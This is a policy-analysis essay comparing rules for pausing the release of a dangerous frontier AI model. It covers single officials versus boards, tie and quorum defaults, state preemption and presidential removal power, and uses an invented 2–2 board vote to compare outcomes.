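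Expiry dates protect developers from restrictions that officials have forgotten or no longer want to defend, because the Secretary must justify continuing them. A developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within fourteen days. The bill does not specify what happens if the Secretary misses that deadline, so the order presumably stays in force until it expires or a court intervenes.

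A more serious weakness is that nobody can make the Secretary act. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the Secretary to reply. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require a report on referrals the Secretary ignored. Courts probably would not force the Secretary to act, since they seldom review decisions not to enforce. Requiring a written answer to each referral would put the same modest pressure on the Secretary that FEC commissioners face when they block a case.

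The Secretary might hesitate for political reasons. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and suspending a leading model could cost a company billions of dollars. The President can also dismiss the Secretary at any time. If the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official, including the President, could act on the same grounds, because the bill makes this procedure the only one available.

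The opposite danger is that a Secretary acts too easily. Apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, the developer may never get an ordinary court ruling on whether it was justified. The hearing offers limited protection, because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could hold up a product launch for six weeks on weak evidence. The written reasons and the notice to Congress would make this embarrassing, but that might not be enough to deter it.

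Deciding alone is also somewhat less accurate. An official who is right 70% of the time misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly suspends 30% of safe ones. Six independent members with the same accuracy, needing four votes to suspend, would miss 26% of dangerous models and wrongly suspend 7% of safe ones, if every seat were filled. But a single official can sign an order the same night, which could matter more than accuracy if a model is already attacking computer networks.

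A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If Congress gave the power to two officials who were each independently right 70% of the time, the share of dangerous models that both missed would fall to 9%, but 51% of safe models would be wrongly suspended by at least one of them. Congress would also have to coordinate the two bills, because the FRONTIER Act recognises an emergency power in another law only if that law expressly refers to the Act.

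Anthropic has supported different versions of this power. Khan notes that in June 2026 it proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from a vindictive official, but the model could remain available while the judge considered the evidence.

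Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and require safety plans and incident reports (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement does not name the official who would hold the emergency authority, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

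### When federal law displaces state law

Some states already regulate frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning public disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which weakens the argument that SB 53 is not "new" because it is already in force.

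States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But they could not replace a federal safety office that failed to do its job. Workers had a similar problem when the National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum and judges stopped New York and California from taking over its cases.

The timing could create a gap even if the federal office worked well. The bill has no separate start date for the ban on state rules, so the ban would apply as soon as the law passed, while federal duties would take effect in stages.

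Developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model from the start. A channel for reporting serious incidents would have to be in place after 180 days, and safety plans and audits after a year. If the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor on day 180, independent assessments would become compulsory about eighteen months after the law passed. In the meantime, a company could drop a precaution that a state had required, even if no federal rule had replaced it yet. Khan had warned of this problem with OpenAI's blueprint, which would also displace state law.

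The case for a single federal law is still reasonable. A model released in California is available in Utah the same day, and a developer that must satisfy several states may spend more effort on paperwork than on safety. OpenAI argues that one national framework would give companies certainty. But the public would be less protected if the state rules ended before the federal ones worked. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

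The June draft had a different safeguard, a three-year time limit. It would have blocked a wider range of state laws on developing AI models, but states would have regained their powers automatically if the federal system had failed. The July bill displaces fewer laws but has no end date, so states would need Congress to act again to regain theirs.

The bill does give states a smaller role in enforcing the federal rules. A state attorney general who opts in can receive reports and sue a developer for penalties if the US Attorney General does not. This could help when federal prosecutors are unwilling to act. However, states opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so an official who never wrote them might also block state enforcement.

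The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would instead let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers would face more varied requirements, but people in a state with its own law would keep some protection if the federal official did nothing.

### Boards inside AI companies

Company boards do vote, but in November 2023 OpenAI's board could not get employees and investors to accept a lawful vote. Four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted for the removal left the board.

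OpenAI gave a Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases. The committee had four members when the company described this power in September 2024. Under the default rule in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, a corporate committee acts by a majority of the members present. Unless OpenAI's own rules differ, a motion to delay a model would fail on a 2–2 vote, and the release would go ahead.

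Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct role. In 2023, Anthropic described it as having five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees do not vote on individual models, so a disagreement or vacancy among them would affect releases slowly, through the board. The trust can resist ordinary commercial pressure, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

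Meta's Oversight Board has a more developed voting procedure, but it decides what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, not whether Meta may release an AI model. A panel tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority. The full board can send a case to a new panel. Meta has promised to follow rulings on individual posts but only to consider the board's wider recommendations. A body overseeing AI models could use the same procedure, though a company might be less willing to promise to follow rulings that could delay its main product.

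### What happens if nobody decides

The table covers the bodies and proposals that deal with testing, restricting or delaying models. "Not specified" means that the bill, blueprint or announcement leaves the point open.

| Body or proposal | Who decides | Votes needed | If there is a tie or an empty post | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Officials under the Commerce Secretary | None | The department fills the post | The developer may release |
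| AI Security Institute (UK) | Officials under a minister | None | The department fills the post | The developer may release |
| EU supervision of general-purpose models | European Commission, with advice from the AI Board | Two-thirds of the board for its own procedures | The Commission can still act | The model stays available |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI's tests | None | Not specified | The developer may release after the deadline |
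| FRONTIER Act: rules and licences | Under Secretary | None | The Secretary appoints a replacement | Some duties start anyway, but independent assessments do not |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | None | An acting secretary takes over | The model stays available, or an existing order expires |
| SAFE AI Act outline: emergency orders | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
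| OpenAI's safety committee | Committee members | A majority of those present, by default | A motion to delay fails | The release goes ahead |

Wherever the table shows what happens to a particular model if the body doesn't act, the model stays available or the developer can release it. Legislators may not have chosen this default deliberately, because people and companies are normally free to do what no law or official forbids, and most of these bodies can only advise or forbid. But the default means that a vacant post, an official who hesitates to act and a shortage of testers all help whoever wants to release a model.

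A single official can also change the outcome without anyone announcing a decision. The public can see when the Federal Election Commission ties on a vote or loses the quorum it needs to act. But an Under Secretary who licenses no assessors may just look slow. If a Secretary ignores a warning, there is no vote to record, and outsiders may not learn of the warning until after an accident.

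## One divided vote on an AI model under seven rules

In this invented case, a developer plans to release an AI model in 30 days. Government testers report that the model broke into a copy of a power company's network with almost no human guidance, and they think it could seriously help with a real cyberattack. The developer answers that the copy was much easier to break into than the real network. An oversight board with five seats, one of them vacant, votes 2–2 on whether to pause the release.

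The 30-day period is realistic. A June 2026 White House order set the same period for government access to certain frontier models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

Day 0 is the day of the vote, and the planned release falls on day 30. A 45-day pause starting then ends on day 75. The board has a quorum of three and acts by a majority of those voting unless a rule requires more. The initial assumptions are that nobody changes their mind, the vacant seat stays vacant, and the chair is one of the two members who want a pause.

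### The result on day 30 and day 75

The last two columns follow the closest real law where one exists.

| Rule | Day 30 | Day 75 | Who must explain | Who can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to pause | Release | Still available | Nobody | Almost nobody, since courts seldom review a failure to act |
| Release deemed granted on day 30 | Release | Still available | Nobody | Nobody, unless the law provides for review |
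| Deemed granted, with written reasons that a court can review | Release | Still available unless a court intervenes | All four members | People or companies harmed by the release |
| A tie counts as a pause | Pause | Pause | The members, in written opinions | The developer |
| Chair's casting vote | Pause | Pause | The chair and the member who agreed | The developer |
| One official may order a 45-day pause | Pause, if the official signs | Release, unless a longer order follows | The official | The developer, first at a hearing |
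| Staff-ordered pause that stands unless a majority lifts it | Pause | Pause | The staff | The developer, first before the board |

Under the first rule, the developer doesn't need permission, and the board is one vote short of stopping the release. Under the second rule, the developer needs permission but gets it automatically on day 30. The model is available either way, but official permission might help the developer in court if victims of an attack later sue.

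Requiring written reasons probably doesn't change the result by day 75. Power companies could ask a court to review the reasons of the two members who favoured release, as happened after the energy regulator's tied vote on PJM's auction rule. That ruling came more than two years after the rule took effect. A judge can sometimes suspend a decision while a case continues, but a developer cannot get back copies of model files it has already published. The requirement is therefore most useful before the vote, when members have to consider whether their reasons would convince a judge.

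If a tie counts as a pause, the developer must win over one of the two cautious members to get the three votes needed to lift it. Nothing forces either member to reconsider, so the pause could last for years. Under a casting-vote rule, the chair imposes the same pause but has to defend that choice.

The single official can order a pause without the board. If the official thinks like one of the four members picked at random, the chance of a pause is one half. In the table, the official signs an order on day 30, on terms like those in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An appeal by the developer can end the order early, because the order lapses seven days after the official decides the appeal, and that decision is due within 30 days. A developer that appeals on day 30 could release its model by day 67, unless the official misses the deadline or issues a longer order.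 The bill requires the official to publish longer orders but not the first one, so the public might never see the reasons for the original pause.

Under the last rule, the testers order the pause before day 30 and the board votes on whether to lift it. The members split 2–2 again, but now the tie keeps the model off the market. The obvious objection is that officials whom nobody elected or confirmed can stop a product indefinitely if two members of a five-seat board support them.

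### Changing one fact at a time

| Rule | Two more members lose their seats before the vote | The warning proves false on day 40 | The chair favours release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to pause | Release | Release on day 30, so no delay | Release |
| Deemed granted, with or without reasons | Release | Release on day 30, so no delay | Release |
| A tie counts as a pause | Release instead of pause | Pause until a cautious member changes sides | Pause, if the chair allows a vote |
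| Chair's casting vote | Release instead of pause | Pause until a cautious member changes sides | Release instead of pause |
| One official | No change | Release by day 54 if the official accepts the correction, otherwise by day 75 | No change |
| Staff-ordered pause | Pause, and the board cannot lift it | Pause until a cautious member changes sides | Pause, if the chair cannot overrule the staff |

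Suppose the president removes two more members before the vote. The remaining two fall short of the three-member quorum, so the board cannot vote. The model is then released under both the rule that treats a tie as a pause and the rule that lets the chair break a tie, because each applies only after a tied vote. A law can close this gap by giving a missing quorum the same effect as a tie, as Congress did for electricity rates. A pause ordered by staff stays in force however weak the evidence is, and the developer has to go to court or wait for new members.

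If the removals come after the vote, a pause that began with a tie or a casting vote also stays in place, because the board can no longer lift it.

The president's choice of which two members to remove can decide the case if the quorum shrinks as members leave, but it makes no difference if the quorum is fixed at three. With a shrinking quorum, a president who wants the model released can remove the two cautious members, and the remaining two can then lift the staff's pause 2–0. A president who wants a pause can instead remove the two who favor release, but this would not work under the first rule, because the two remaining members cannot cast the three votes it requires.

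Now suppose all four members keep their seats, but on day 40 the testers discover a contractor had left an administrator's password in a file on the test network. The model cannot get in without the password. Under the first three rules, the model has been available since day 30, so the false warning has delayed nobody. Under the other four, it has delayed the developer by ten days. If neither cautious member accepts the correction, a pause that only a majority can lift will continue past day 75, even though the testers have withdrawn the evidence for it. Letting staff cancel their own order would fix this for the last rule.

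The single official's pause is the only one that expires automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that applied on day 40 to have the order lifted would get an answer by day 54. If the official refused, the order would still expire on day 75 unless a longer one replaced it.

If the warning had been true, attackers could have been using the model for ten days by day 40 under the first three rules. Deciding whether preventing this is worth a ten-day delay requires the same comparison of losses as choosing the default for a tie.

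Finally, suppose that the warning still stands but the chair is one of the two members who favour release. The casting vote now releases the model, although the four members and their views are unchanged. Bednar found that the president appoints or designates the chair on 22 of 24 commissions, so a casting vote will often go the president's way. A president who could replace the chair at will could get the model released by naming a different member as chair, without firing anyone.

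The chair could also change the result under two rules that do not mention a chair. If a tie counts as a pause, a chair who sets the agenda could leave the motion off until day 31. If staff can order a pause, a chair who directs the staff could tell them not to. The FDIC's chair used this kind of control against the board's majority, as Phillips (2023) describes. To prevent this, legislators could require a vote within a set number of days after a warning and let testers order a pause without the chair's approval.

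### One head or several

The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Ariel Dobkin argued in 2019 that Congress should normally put a new agency under a single director. Bednar and Phillips cite them to show that a single head makes it clearer who is responsible. If the official in the invented case allows the model's release and criminals use it to black out a city, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas after a 2–2 vote each side can blame the other.

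Much of the American debate concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to regulate products such as mortgages and credit cards. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, defended the bureau's single-director design in a letter (*CFPB*), arguing that boards are slow and that vacancies can paralyse them. The invented case supports the point about vacancies. The argument about speed is weaker, because a board whose staff can order a pause can respond as quickly as a director.

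The first argument for boards is that their members deliberate. Romano, in *Does Agency Structure Affect Agency Decisionmaking?* (2019), argues that members with different views catch errors that one person would miss, and that the rules they agree on last longer. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* argues that members influence how an agency works even when they are outvoted. Their dissents can also alert outsiders to a problem. In a 2005 case that Romano describes, the D.C. Circuit cited commissioners' dissents when it struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. When a single official ignores a warning, there is no colleague of equal rank who has seen the same test results and can object in public.

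Sitaraman and Dobkin accept that deliberation and dissent have some value but think people greatly overrate them. They also suggest that regulated companies may capture boards more easily than single directors. Romano replies that there is no evidence for this, and that winning over several people with opposing views should be harder than winning over one.

In the invented case, how easily the developer can capture the decision depends on how many people it has to persuade. It needs one person if a single official decides, two of the four members if a pause needs three votes, and three of the four if a tie counts as a pause. A board whose default favours the developer is therefore easier to capture than one would expect from its size.

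Supporters of boards also value continuity. In *What Humphrey's Legacy Protects* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), a commissioner whom Trump had removed argues that bipartisan boards encourage consensus and so make policy more predictable. The communications regulator's repeated reversals on net neutrality are a clear counterexample. Members also leave sooner than they used to, with ordinary commissioners' average time in office falling from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s, slightly less than one presidential term (Phillips 2024).

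Congress has created many boards, but that is little evidence of how well they work. Credit Slips' *CFPB Commission Structure Proposals* (2016) traces the habit to the regulation of railway rates in 1887, where it made sense to give several interests a voice in setting prices. Congress then copied the structure for agencies that did not set rates, such as the Federal Trade Commission, without discussing a single director as an alternative. The blog suggests that the chance to hand out more jobs was part of the appeal.

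Political advantage has shaped the argument too. For years, Republicans proposed turning the CFPB into a bipartisan commission. In June 2017, with a Republican in the White House, the Republican House instead passed a bill that kept the single director but let the president dismiss them at will. Romano considers the timing "more than a coincidence". Democrats had also wavered. The House version of the original law switched from a director to a commission before Congress settled on a director.

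### How little the performance studies can settle

Romano also provides one of the few direct comparisons of agencies with different structures, the CFPB and three commissions that regulate securities, commodity trading and consumer products. The study classified 684 significant rules and guidance documents, most of them from 2011 to 2016, by whether the agency had formally asked for public comments and answered them before adopting a final rule. The CFPB did so for 25% of its actions (the article also gives a figure of 29%), compared with 50% to 58% for the three commissions in the same years.

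The difference is large, but the single director may not explain it. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, while the three commissions depend on Congress for their budgets, so the study cannot separate the effect of leadership from that of funding. Some of the bureau's shortcuts were also routine, since 15 of the 25 rules it issued on an interim basis mostly carried over existing rules from the agencies it replaced.

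The study did not measure the quality of the rules. More public consultation may well improve a rule that will last for years, but a 30-day dispute over one model leaves little time for it.

In a memo for its lawyers, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2025), which had earlier defended the CFPB's single director, cited a 1978 study as evidence in favour of boards. The study found that panels of judges decided claims for social security benefits more consistently than judges sitting alone and made fewer extreme decisions. But a panel can be consistently wrong, and consistency is more valuable when thousands of similar claims arrive each year than when a body sees a handful of very different AI models.

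Single-headed agencies have their own weakness, which is vacancy at the top. Bednar and Phillips cite several studies that found worse performance during such vacancies, even though an acting official can usually exercise the post's legal powers. None of these studies shows whether a board or a director would make fewer serious mistakes about a dangerous technology. The choice therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, which only weakly supports a general preference for either.

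### Boards whose members a president can fire

For six years, boards had a legal advantage over single directors. *The Political Economy of the Removal Power* (Sitaraman, 2020) explains that in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the bureau's director at will but appeared to let Congress keep protecting members of commissions. This gave legislators who wanted a regulator with some independence from the White House a strong reason to choose a board. The Court removed most of that reason in June 2026, when it voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and explicitly overruled its 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

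Boards whose members never had legal protection show what could follow. Before the ruling, Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* reported that Trump's removals had left nearly 40% of one group of these boards with no Democratic member. At the Federal Trade Commission, Trump removed the two Democrats and left their seats empty, and the news site LAist notes that any later president can do the same. A commentator on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, expects the ruling to also encourage lawsuits against party limits and quorum rules. If those suits succeeded, a president could fill an AI board with allies and let a few of them run it.

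Members who serve at will can still question testers, notice each other's mistakes and publish dissents. But they can lose their jobs over a vote, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, and *Slaughter* is too recent for anyone to know how much their behaviour will change. Custom may protect technical judgement even where the law does not, though a new AI regulator would have no such custom to rely on. Politicians traditionally left the US Food and Drug Administration's scientific decisions to specialists, even though the president can dismiss the agency's single head, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided But Changes Little*.

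Even if its members lack courage, a board still has one advantage over a single official. A president can fire members quickly but normally needs the Senate to add new ones. If a pause takes three votes, a president who wants a model released can fire members who favour a pause until fewer than three remain. But a president who wants to punish a developer cannot create a third vote for a pause by firing the members who object. With a single official who serves at will, the president can both prevent a pause and force one. If staff order the pause and the board needs a fixed quorum to lift it, firing members can keep the pause in place but cannot end it.
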